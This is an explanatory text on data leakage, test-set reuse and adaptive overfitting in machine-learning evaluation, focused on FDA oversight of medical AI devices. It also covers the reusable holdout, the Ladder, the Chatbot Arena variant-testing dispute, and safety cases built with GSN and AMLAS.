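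Developers can fix this by randomly assigning patients, instead of individual scans, to the training and test sets. This requires a patient number on every scan, but hospitals often remove those numbers before sharing data. Replacing each number with a code that is the same on all of a patient's scans protects privacy and still lets the developer keep those scans in one set.

### A random split of one hospital's data

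Now suppose the developer splits the data by patient, but every patient comes from the same hospital. The hospital has two scanners and sends the most worrying cases to the newer one. Of 1,000 test scans, 500 come from each scanner, and 450 of those from the new scanner show disease, compared with 50 from the old one. A model that labelled every scan from the new scanner "disease" and every scan from the old one "no disease" would get 900 right, or 90 per cent, but it would miss every sick patient at a hospital that has only the old scanner.

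The FDA gives similar examples in its draft, such as photographs of skin cancer that include a ruler. It warns that a false pattern is particularly hard to spot when the same misleading clue is in both the development data and the final test data. A random split almost guarantees that the clue will be in both.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (John Zech and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on X-rays from two American institutions. The researchers measured how often the model ranked an X-ray with pneumonia above one without, where guessing gives 0.5. The figure was 0.93 on held-out X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.82 on X-rays from a third. Pneumonia was far more common in the data from one of the two training institutions, and the researchers found that their networks could identify almost perfectly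 which one an X-ray came from. Identifying the institution was therefore a useful shortcut for predicting pneumonia in X-rays from those two, but not from the third.

### Synthetic test data

A developer with 200 scans of a rare tumour might use them all to train both a detector and a generator that produces 2,000 artificial scans for testing. This in effect tests the detector on rearranged training data. The two sets share no records, and the artificial scans show no real patients, but the generator has learned only what the 200 scans contain. If none of them shows a tumour close to the chest wall, the artificial ones are unlikely to either, and the test will not reveal that the detector misses such tumours. Making 20,000 artificial scans would narrow the margin of error but add no new patients.

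Synthetic data are more useful if the generator was trained on data from hospitals that supplied none of the device's training data, or if the developer adds blur and noise to real test scans to see when the device fails. In its draft, the FDA does not ban synthetic data but recommends that manufacturers explain fully how they generated the data and why they suit their purpose. An honest explanation for the tumour detector would reveal the problem.

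### Preprocessing on the whole data set

Developers usually clean and adjust data before training, and doing this before splitting the data into training and test sets is convenient. Some of these adjustments are nearly harmless. For example, if a developer rescales the brightness of all scans using the average over the whole data set, the test scans influence that average, but with thousands of scans the effect is tiny.

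Choosing which measurements to use before splitting the data is much more dangerous. In their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman imagine 50 samples in two equal groups, with 5,000 random measurements for each sample. The measurements are unrelated to the groups, so no method can have a true error rate below 50 per cent. The analyst picks the 100 measurements that correlate best with the groups across all 50 samples, and only then separates training from test data. The measured error rate is about 3 per cent, because the analyst has already used the test answers to choose the measurements. Splitting the data first and fitting every step on the training data alone avoids this error.

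The FDA's draft also allows developers to remove incomplete or faulty records from the training data, but they should process test data only in ways that represent what the device will encounter in use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test scans are blurred, and the device is right on 60 per cent of those and 90 per cent of the clear ones. Its accuracy on all 1,000 scans is 87 per cent. If the developer discards the blurred scans, it can report 90 per cent, even though no information has leaked from the test set. Discarding them is legitimate only if the finished device also rejects blurred scans.

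### A product built on somebody else's model

A developer can fix each of these problems if it knows what data the model was trained on, but a company that builds a diagnostic tool on a third-party language model generally doesn't know this.

Asking the supplier may not settle the matter, because the supplier may have commercial reasons to withhold the information or may not know. In a 2024 paper for an advisory meeting, the FDA noted that developers of generative models typically cannot know everything in their data sets. It also said it might need information about the underlying model's training data, which "may not be trivial for a manufacturer to obtain", and it qualified its expectations with "as reasonably as possible".

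The manufacturer can still choose test data that the supplier is unlikely to have had. Public data sets are the worst choice, because anyone who collects training data from the internet may have collected them. Records that have never left a hospital's computers are better, although a doctor may have published some of the cases in a journal. Records created after the supplier finished training are the safest. If the supplier froze the model in March and the patients had their scans in June, those scans cannot have been in the training data.

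The June scans do not solve everything. The supplier may have earlier scans of the same patients, or thousands of others from the same hospital. The guarantee also applies only to the version that the manufacturer tested. If the supplier replaces it in September, the June scans are older than the new model. And if the manufacturer ran its test over the internet, it sent the test cases to the supplier, so the contract needs to forbid their use in training. (Statistical tests can look for signs that a model has seen particular data, with limitations of their own.)

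In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA holds that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, whoever made the underlying model. The paper also suggests voluntary master files. A model supplier would send the FDA information about its model, and a manufacturer could refer to that information in an application with the supplier's permission.

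*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, reports that master files could cover the provenance of training data. It adds that the FDA names data contamination as a weakness of public benchmarks and asks how to make the scheme useful when suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". A master file would be an improvement because a supplier might tell a regulator in confidence what it would not tell a customer, and Hall Render's *FDA seeks input on the future of GenAI enabled medical device oversight* (2026) describes the information as going directly to the agency. But a statement of provenance is likely to list sources, not individual scans. An entry such as "licensed radiology archives" would alert a reviewer to a possible overlap without confirming one.

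The discussion paper's ideas on testing may help more. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the FDA is considering two stages. The first would be benchmarking on reusable tests, where contamination is a serious risk. The second would confirm the results in more realistic conditions. One option is "shadow deployment", in which the device runs on current cases but the clinicians treating the patients don't see its answers. A model frozen before those cases arose cannot have been trained on them. If a device does well on benchmarks but noticeably worse in shadow deployment, the manufacturer has good reason to suspect contamination, although a difference in patients could also explain the gap.

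### Leakage across the sciences

Leakage is a problem in many fields, not only among medical device makers. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected published reviews that had found leakage in 17 fields, including radiology, genomics, computer security and political science. The reviews identified 294 affected papers. This is a count of known cases, not a rate, because it depends on where reviewers had looked.

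Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the errors into eight types. The examples here are illustrations:

| Group | Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No clean separation | No test set | Reporting the score on the training data |
| No clean separation | Preprocessing on both sets together | Filling gaps with averages from all patients |
| No clean separation | Choosing measurements on both sets together | Picking the genes that best match the disease in the whole data set |
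| No clean separation | Duplicates | One scan filed under two names |
| Illegitimate information | A measurement that gives away the answer | Predicting high blood pressure from a prescription for it |
| Wrong test set | Overlap in time | Training on data from after the events in the test set |
| Wrong test set | Related samples | Two scans of one patient |
| Wrong test set | Biased selection | Leaving out the borderline cases |

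A test set can come from new patients at a new hospital in a later year and still be worthless if it includes prescriptions that give away the diagnosis. The device would not have the prescription when a doctor needed the diagnosis. Checking for this kind of leak is therefore a useful addition to the degrees of independence.

They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. The advantage largely disappeared once they corrected the leakage. In one paper, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together.

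By 2024 the running list that Kapoor and Narayanan keep online had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (2024), Matthew Rosenblatt and colleagues used brain scans from four data sets to measure how much different kinds of leakage matter. Choosing measurements based on the whole data set, and letting the same person appear in both the training and test sets, drastically inflated the results. Other kinds had minor effects, and leakage did more harm in small data sets. An auditor with limited time should therefore check for those two kinds of leakage first, at least with data of this sort.

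### What authorised devices disclose

The FDA publishes a summary for each device it authorises, and these summaries are often all that a hospital can read about the test data. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Eric Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the summaries of 130 AI devices. Of these devices, 93 had no public report of an evaluation at more than one site.

Later studies suggest that disclosure is still poor. John Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, looked at 691 devices cleared up to 2023. The summaries omitted the study design for 47 per cent of the devices, the size of the training data for 53 per cent, and demographic information for 96 per cent. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scores 1,012 devices on 17 items of information.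 The average score was 3.3, and most summaries did not identify the source of the test data.

These studies measure what manufacturers made public, not what they told the FDA. A company may have tested its device at six new hospitals, described all six in its confidential application and left them out of the public summary. So the findings don't show that the tests were bad, but they do mean that a hospital usually can't check whether its own patients were in the training data or whether anyone tested the device outside the hospital that supplied that data. The FDA's January 2025 draft includes an example of a fuller public summary, which is another reason finalizing the draft matters.

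### When data are scarce

Strict separation leaves less data for training, which is a problem for developers who have very little. If only 60 patients with a rare disease have suitable scans, setting aside 12 for testing leaves 48 for training, and the model may be worse as a result. The test result would also be imprecise. With a measured accuracy of about 80 per cent on 12 patients, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly 23 percentage points either way. A developer could fairly question whether strict separation benefits patients in such a case.

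The standard solution is cross-validation, here with five groups of 12 patients. Each patient is in the test set exactly once, for a model trained without that patient's data. By the same formula, the margin shrinks to about 10 points.

That margin is too optimistic because any two of the five models share 36 of their 48 training patients, so their errors are related and the 60 results are not fully independent. Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no method can estimate the uncertainty without bias in every case from a single round. Cross-validation also tests five models, but the product is normally a sixth, trained on all 60 patients, and the developer has to assume that it performs about as well.

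Cross-validation also doesn't remove a source shared by the training and test data. If all 60 patients come from the same hospital, so does every test group. If 15 patients come from each of four hospitals, the developer can train on three hospitals and test on the fourth, repeating this until each hospital has been the test group once. This still uses all the data and separates the sites as well as the patients, so there is little reason to divide patients at random when the hospital is on record. The developer still has to do all preprocessing inside each round, and any results used to choose between versions become tuning results.

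A small developer can't always obtain a separate test set, but that doesn't entitle it to describe cross-validation as an independent test, because the AI Act permits such reuse of training data only for validation. The FDA's recommendation on separate sites applies only "in general", so it allows an exception if the manufacturer can justify one.

For a rare disease, the most sensible solution may be to collect some of the evidence after the device goes on sale. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before the sale of a generative AI device in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. If it did, a developer could launch a device based on cross-validation across hospitals and then test it on each new patient. With 20 new patients a year, the developer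 would have 60 test cases after three years that had not been used in training, as long as it did not retrain the device on them.

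## How repeated testing turns a test set into tuning data

A test set can come from a different employer or hospital, share nothing with the training data, and still lose its independence if the developer uses its scores to adjust the system. Suppose the recruitment company tests its tool on the 1,500 locked-away applications, dislikes the score, changes a setting and tests again. The applications never enter the training program, but their scores guide the company's changes. After enough rounds, the company has tuned the tool to those applications, and the test set has become a second set of validation data.

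The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes choosing settings by test score as common practice, and suggests that researchers accept it because they are comparing their model with others tuned the same way. That may be fair for comparing models, but a regulator needs to know how often a system will be wrong, which can't be learned by comparing inflated scores.

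### The best of 100 equal versions

Suppose a developer builds 100 versions of a system, each with a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and scores them all on the same 1,000 items. Some versions get more than 800 right by luck, and others fewer. The standard deviation of a score, roughly its typical distance from the true accuracy, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points.

A single version has only about a 1 per cent chance of scoring 83 per cent or more. If the versions' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is 80 + 2.5 × 1.26, or about 83 per cent.

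If the developer picks the winner and reports 83 per cent, every word of the report is true. But the winner will get 80 per cent of new items right, like the other 99 versions. The same calculation gives the expected best score in other cases:

| Versions | Test items | Correlation between scores | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 81.9% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 83.2% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 84.1% |
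| 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 81.0% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 81.0% |

It is fine to choose the version that scores highest, and if the versions really differ, that version is probably one of the better ones. But it is a mistake to report the score used to choose it. If the chosen version were tested alone on 1,000 new items, its expected score would be 80 per cent.

### Learning from coin flips

A developer who uses earlier scores to build new versions can be misled much more. Suppose the correct answers to 1,000 yes-or-no items are set by coin flips, so no system can expect to score above 50 per cent on new items. The developer writes 100 programs that guess at random and scores each one on the test. The developer then reverses all the answers of any program that scored below half, and takes the majority answer of the 100 programs on each item.

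The vote scores about 60 per cent on those 1,000 items:

1. A random guesser's score averages 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.58 points.
2. Reversing a program that scored 48 per cent gives one that scores 52. The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is 0.8 standard deviations, so after the reversals the average score is 50 + 0.8 × 1.58, or 51.26 per cent.
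3. On any one item, the expected number of correct votes is therefore 51.26 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5.
4. The majority is right if more than 50 votes are correct (a coin settles ties). Since 50 is a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean, this happens about 60 per cent of the time.

On fresh items, the vote scores 50 per cent. The reversals don't help because a program that was unlucky on the first 1,000 coin flips is no more likely to be unlucky on the next. The best single program would have scored about 54 per cent on the original items, so combining the programs more than doubles the false gain.

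Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use a version of this trick to attack the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, discarding the programs that score below half instead of reversing them. In their simulation, the leaderboard scored entries on 4,000 of 12,000 random labels, and the attacker saw only the scores. The attacker's final entry looked much better than chance on those 4,000 labels but scored about 50 per cent on the other 8,000. A tuning program that keeps whatever raises the test score and drops the rest does something similar, even if an honest developer would not do this on purpose.

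### What the mathematics guarantees

For a version that the developer fixes before the test, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. If the test set has *n* randomly drawn items, the chance that the score misses the true accuracy by more than *ε* is at most

2 × exp(−2*ε*²*n*).

With 1,000 items, the score is therefore within 4.3 percentage points of the truth with at least 95 per cent probability. If the developer fixes *k* versions in advance, the chance that any of their scores is off by more than *ε* is at most *k* times the bound for a single version. At the same 95 per cent probability, the margin is 6.4 points for 100 versions and 9.4 points for a million. It grows slowly because it increases only with the square root of the logarithm of *k*.

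The guarantee fails when a version depends on earlier scores. The vote in the coin-flip example was the 101st entry, and its score was 10 points too high, well outside the margin for 101 versions fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt prove that the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), much faster than it does for versions fixed in advance. The developer could restore the guarantee by testing each version on different items, but 100 versions would get only 10 items each, and the margin would be 64 points.

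A better solution is to tell the developer less, and Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) give a simple argument for this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Suppose the developer has a fixed method for choosing its next version and has learned only ten yes-or-no answers from the test set, such as whether each version passed. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of answers, so the developer could build at most 1,024 different next versions. A guarantee for 1,024 versions fixed in advance covers all of them, with a margin of 7.3 points. Exact scores would allow far more sequences and make the margin much wider.

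### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues turned this idea into a "reusable holdout". The developer can do anything with the training data but can query the test set only through a program called Thresholdout, which computes a model version's accuracy on both sets. If the two figures are close, the developer learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the test score with random noise added.

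Thresholdout's noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that reveal very little about any one record. If the answers hardly depend on any single test item, the developer can't tune its system to the items. The number of queries Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the number that expose overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size. This condition can be hard to meet for large models that memorise much of their training data. Their training accuracy may be far above their test accuracy every time, so nearly every query would count towards that limit.

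The Ladder is simpler. Blum and Hardt designed it for leaderboards, where only the best score so far matters:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point.
2. A participant submits a version, and the program scores it on the test set.
3. If the score beats the participant's previous best by more than the step, the program rounds it to the nearest step and publishes it as the new best.
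4. Otherwise, the program shows the previous best again.

If the published score rises only in one-point steps and the best so far is 80 per cent, a version that scores 80.6 gets a published score of 80, and one that scores 81.3 gets 81. The published score can rise at most about 100 times, however many versions the participant submits, so most submissions reveal very little about the test set.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with *k* submissions and *n* test items, the error of the best published score is at most proportional to the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*. This worst-case bound is a large improvement on √(*k*/*n*) when there are many submissions, but with 1,000 items and 100 submissions it guarantees only that the error stays below about 33 points. The Ladder did much better in their simulated attack, where the bias was no larger than the best of the same number of random entries would show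 by luck. They also reran a real photo-rating competition with the Ladder, using its 1,785 submissions, and the rankings hardly changed.

The Ladder assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A company would have the same problem if it let five teams query the same test set separately and then share their results.

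### Why reuse often does less harm than feared

Reuse seems to do less harm in practice than in the coin-flip example, even on the most popular public test sets. Researchers have compared image-recognition models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for many years. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it and ran existing models on the new images. The models ranked in nearly the same order as before. Their accuracy fell, but Recht and colleagues attributed this mainly to slightly harder images, not to reuse.

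Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied about a hundred machine-learning competitions hosted by the company Kaggle. Participants see their scores on a public part of the test set while they compete, and a private part decides the final ranking. Thousands of teams may submit entries, which creates many chances to overfit, but the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), the authors say they were "deeply surprised" by such results and add that public scores were a very good guide to the private ranking.

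Several things may explain this. Many of these test sets have at least 10,000 items. Competing models also tend to make the same mistakes, so one is less likely to beat the others by luck, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues and the last row of the table above illustrates. Overfitting is harder when there are many possible answers instead of two. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who check only whether their latest version clearly beats their previous best are in effect using the Ladder without knowing it.

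This offers limited reassurance to the provider of a high-risk system. Its test set may contain only a few hundred patients and two possible answers, and its tuning may be automatic. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that in about 40 per cent of automatic tuning runs, the chosen settings did worse on new data than settings tried earlier. A stable ranking also does not show that a model is accurate enough to use. If every model's measured accuracy were five points too high, the ranking would be the same, but a tool that scored the required 80 per cent would be only 75 per cent accurate.

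### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks chatbots. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. New prompts arrive constantly, so developers cannot simply train a model to memorise the test. But they can still enter many variants and choose the one with the highest score, which is partly due to chance.

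*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased variants without having to publish all the scores. Meta had 27 variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, or 43 including the leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories had none. The paper acknowledges that many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

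To measure the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from choosing the best of many variants, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

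Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It replied that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also said that the two identical copies' scores did not really differ, because their margins of error overlapped. In its own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fell towards zero as new votes came in. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the researchers' simulation mixed the effect of finding a truly better variant, which is part of what a benchmark is for, with the effect of benefiting from noise.

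That distinction is sound, and the simulated 100 points should not be read as pure luck. But the overlapping margins don't answer the complaint that a company able to publish either score will publish the higher one, even though everyone agrees that the two copies were equally good. Given the reported margins of about 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would gain roughly 20 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates the gain from 27 variants at between 32 and 56 points, depending on how the evaluation is set up.

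Arena also emphasised that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Simon Willison, who writes a blog on software and AI, was disappointed by this answer because it did not address the cherry-picking. The public never saw the number of failed attempts, which is useful information about a developer.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting each company to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena promised a narrower change: if a company has tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena will label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in. Votes cast after the company chooses which variant to release are free of selection bias, so this should work if the published score eventually comes mostly from those votes. A provider with a fixed test set doesn't get a steady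 supply of new items, so it has to set some aside in advance.

### A log and a plan

A reader who sees "83 per cent on 1,000 items" in the technical documentation cannot tell whether this was the first run or the hundredth, and the test logs that Annex IV requires may not settle it. A log that did would have an entry for every run, including failed and abandoned ones, with:

- the date and the person who ran the test
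- the exact versions of the system and the test set
- the results, and who saw them
- what the developer changed afterwards

Without a record of the changes, an auditor could count the runs but not tell whether the developer had chosen all the versions in advance or built each one in response to the last score. The 6.4-point guarantee for 100 versions holds only in the first case. Even a log that looks complete may omit runs, because an engineer with a copy of the test set can run it elsewhere and record nothing. It is therefore better to keep the test set on a server that makes the log entries automatically.

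The developer also needs an analysis plan, dated before the first run, that fixes the version to test, the metric, the pass mark, the groups to report and the rules for excluding items. Without this plan, one run can give the developer many chances to pass. With five possible metrics and four ways to exclude faulty records, the developer has 20 results to choose from, but the log would record only one test.

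If the system fails its final test, the developer may reasonably use the results to improve it, but then needs new data for the next final test. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and using each one as validation data after a round of testing. This is good advice when data are plentiful. With 300 patients, however, three test sets of 100 would each have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points at 80 per cent accuracy, so a small developer may have to accept some reuse and control it.

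### When a medical device is retrained

Manufacturers of AI devices face this problem every time they update a product. Suppose a manufacturer retrains a device monthly for two years, always tests it on the same 1,000 cases, and releases any version that scores at least 82 per cent. If the true accuracy stays at 80 per cent, each version has about a 6 per cent chance of passing. If the versions' errors are independent, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one of the 24 versions passes.

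In its December 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans, which cover updates agreed in advance, the FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent bias from "learning substantial information about the test data set and results". It also expects them to set acceptance criteria and statistical methods in advance, and to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest one. If a version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This is sensible when a scanner was faulty, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to look for excuses to retest.

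More detailed advice appears in the FDA's guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in radiology images. The agency discourages repeated use of test data and prefers newly acquired cases, while recognising that these are hard to obtain. A manufacturer that wants to reuse cases should show that this does not introduce unreasonable bias. The recommended controls are to:

- draw the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time
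- retire images from outdated equipment or methods
- set a small, fixed limit on how often each case can be used
- keep the data behind a "firewall", so that the developers see only summary results
- log each access, with the person, the test conditions and the summary results

The audit trail should also cover results that the manufacturer never reported to the agency. This is the information that Arena's readers lacked.

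The FDA also recommends reporting results separately for reused and new cases. Suppose a device scores 86 per cent on 600 reused cases and 80 per cent on 400 new ones. The 95 per cent margin for the difference is about 5 points, so a gap of 6 is hard to attribute to chance. If the two groups of patients are otherwise similar, tuning to the reused cases is a likely explanation. A gap of 3 points would be inconclusive. A reviewer can easily make this comparison without access to the images or the model.

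FDA has also tested the reusable holdout for this purpose. Its *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes experiments in which researchers repeatedly retrained several kinds of model and tested them on the same fairly small data set. With ordinary reuse, measured performance rose well above true performance. Thresholdout, a reusable holdout method, reduced this bias but made the estimates less certain. For a manufacturer with a few hundred cases, the added uncertainty could hide the small improvement an update was meant to deliver, and collecting new cases may be the only way to show it.

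## What a safety case is and how its argument is built

Suppose a manufacturer tests its medical device once, on new patients, following a plan it wrote in advance. It can then report a trustworthy figure, for example that the device finds 95 per cent of urgent cases. But a hospital can't tell from that figure alone whether the device is safe to use. In the safety case, the manufacturer has to explain why 95 per cent is enough, what happens to the patients the device misses, and why the hospital's patients resemble the ones in the test.

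Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, stress that a safety case is about outcomes rather than the developer's conduct. A developer can follow the standard and use the latest testing methods and still produce a dangerous product. The safety case's author also bears the burden of proof, because reviewers should treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

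### The parts of the argument

For example, a hospital might use a tool that sorts chest scans so that radiologists read the urgent ones first. The developer's top claim is that the tool is acceptably safe for sorting adult chest scans at this hospital. The context for this claim specifies the scanner models and the version of the tool, and defines "acceptably safe" as causing no more harm through delay than reading the scans in order of arrival.

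The developer then reasons that the tool can delay urgent patients either by ranking their scans too low or by marking so many harmless scans as urgent that they crowd the front of the queue. This leads to three sub-claims:

- The tool marks at least 95 per cent of urgent scans as urgent.
- It marks at most 10 per cent of the other scans as urgent.
- A radiologist reads every scan within 24 hours, whatever the tool's mark.

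The evidence is a test report for the first two sub-claims and the hospital's reading times for the third. The developer also assumes, without proving it, that the mix of patients will stay about the same.

A defeater is a reason to doubt any part of the argument. For example, a reviewer might accept all three sub-claims and still object that the 5 per cent of urgent patients whom the tool misses could wait longer than if patients were seen in order of arrival. The developer would then have to show that faster treatment for the other 95 per cent outweighs these longer waits, or admit that the top claim is too strong.

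### Two notations

Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams. Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and its current definition is in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body. The company Adelard developed a simpler notation, which it describes in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built on CAE in their framework *Assurance 2.0* (2020). *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) includes side claims and defeaters among the framework's parts.

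| Part | In the example | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The tool is acceptably safe for sorting these scans | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
| Context | Scanner models, tool version, meaning of "acceptably safe" | Context | Text within the claim |
| Argument | Argue over each way the tool could delay an urgent patient | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument |
| Sub-claim | The tool marks at least 95 per cent of urgent scans as urgent | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
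| Evidence | The test report | Solution (circle) | Evidence |
| Assumption | The mix of patients stays about the same | Assumption (oval with an A) | Side claim (*Assurance 2.0*) |
| Defeater | Some test patients also appear in the training data | Challenge (dashed arrow) | Defeater (*Assurance 2.0*) |

In GSN, a context or an assumption applies to everything beneath the element it is attached to. A hollow diamond marks a claim that the author has deliberately left without support. GSN forbids loops, so a developer may not use the tool's agreement with the labels to argue that the tool is accurate and then use the same agreement to argue that the labels are right.

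If test patients also appear in the training data, the defeater belongs on the link between the test result and the claim about new patients. The test report may still be accurate, since the tool did find 95 per cent of the urgent scans in the test. SCSC warns against rejecting sound evidence in such cases and recommends challenging the link instead. Without that link, the sub-claim has no support, and neither does the top claim until the developer runs a new test.

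Adelard treats the argument element as optional where the reasoning is simple or familiar to the reader. Omitting it is risky for test results, because leakage breaks the reasoning that leads from the result to the claim. If the developer draws a line from "test report" to "finds 95 per cent of urgent scans" without explaining it, a reviewer may not notice that the argument relies on the test being independent.

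Neither notation makes an argument true, and a tidy diagram can hold a bad one.

### From nuclear plants to learned systems

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). At the time, showing that a plant was safe mostly meant showing that its design followed the rules. Buhl and colleagues describe how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited this approach in energy, petrochemicals and transport, because a company could obey every rule without assessing the dangers of its plant as a whole. Safety cases required the operator to assess those dangers. They later spread to defence, aerospace, healthcare, high-rise buildings and self-driving cars, and in some of these industries an operator needs an approved safety case to get a licence.

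These industries could mostly trace each safety requirement to a part. If a valve has to close within two seconds, an engineer can point to the valve, the circuit that controls it and the test of both. With a system learned from data, nobody can point to the part that recognises pedestrians. In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) call the underlying problem the "semantic gap". Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, so developers supply examples instead, and no one can check the result line by line against a specification.

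As a result, data and tests have to support much more of the argument. A developer who discovers that its test set leaked may have little other evidence, whereas a bridge engineer who loses one load test can still rely on the drawings and the physics.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The best-known method for building such an argument is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, wrote it at the University of York for models that learn from labelled examples before they go into use. It has six stages, each of which produces documents and a piece of the GSN argument:

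1. Scoping. Engineers decide what the whole system needs from the learned component. A car might need it to identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away.
2. Safety requirements. They turn that need into something measurable. For example, the model must detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, place them within five pixels of their true position, and do so whatever their pose.
3. Data management. They specify what data would be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then collect three separate data sets and check them.
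4. Model learning. Developers build candidate models, test them and choose one, recording their reasons in a log.
5. Verification. People who are sufficiently independent of the developers check the chosen model against every safety requirement, by testing, by mathematical proof or both.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the model in the system, test the two together and plan for its errors.

Developers can rarely collect complete data in stage 3. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a model that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, not counting dirt or graffiti. The developer has to list the missing combinations and argue that the gaps are acceptable.

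The three data sets do not match the usual terms exactly:

| AMLAS data set | Purpose | Who may see it | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development data | Fitting models and tuning settings | Developers | Training and validation data |
| Internal test data | Comparing candidate models | Developers, but not for creating the candidates | Often "test set" |
| Verification data | Checking the chosen model | The verification team only | Held-out test set |

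Developers may repeat the cycle of building and internal testing many times, which turns the internal test data into tuning data. AMLAS accounts for this by requiring later verification on data kept from the developers, so the safety case doesn't depend on the internal test score alone.

The barrier between developers and the verification data covers information about the data as well as the files. The team that collects the data looks for realistic situations that could make the model fail, such as a vehicle driving on the wrong side of an icy road in fog. Developers who knew about that situation could train the model to handle it without improving its performance in other rare combinations of conditions. For the most critical systems, the verification team may need to belong to a different organisation from the developers.

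This requirement is stricter than anything the EU AI Act expressly requires, and it is part of the safety argument itself. The GSN pattern for stage 5 includes a claim that verification was independent of development, supported by a log of how the team kept the data from the developers. A reviewer can therefore challenge that claim and ask for the log.

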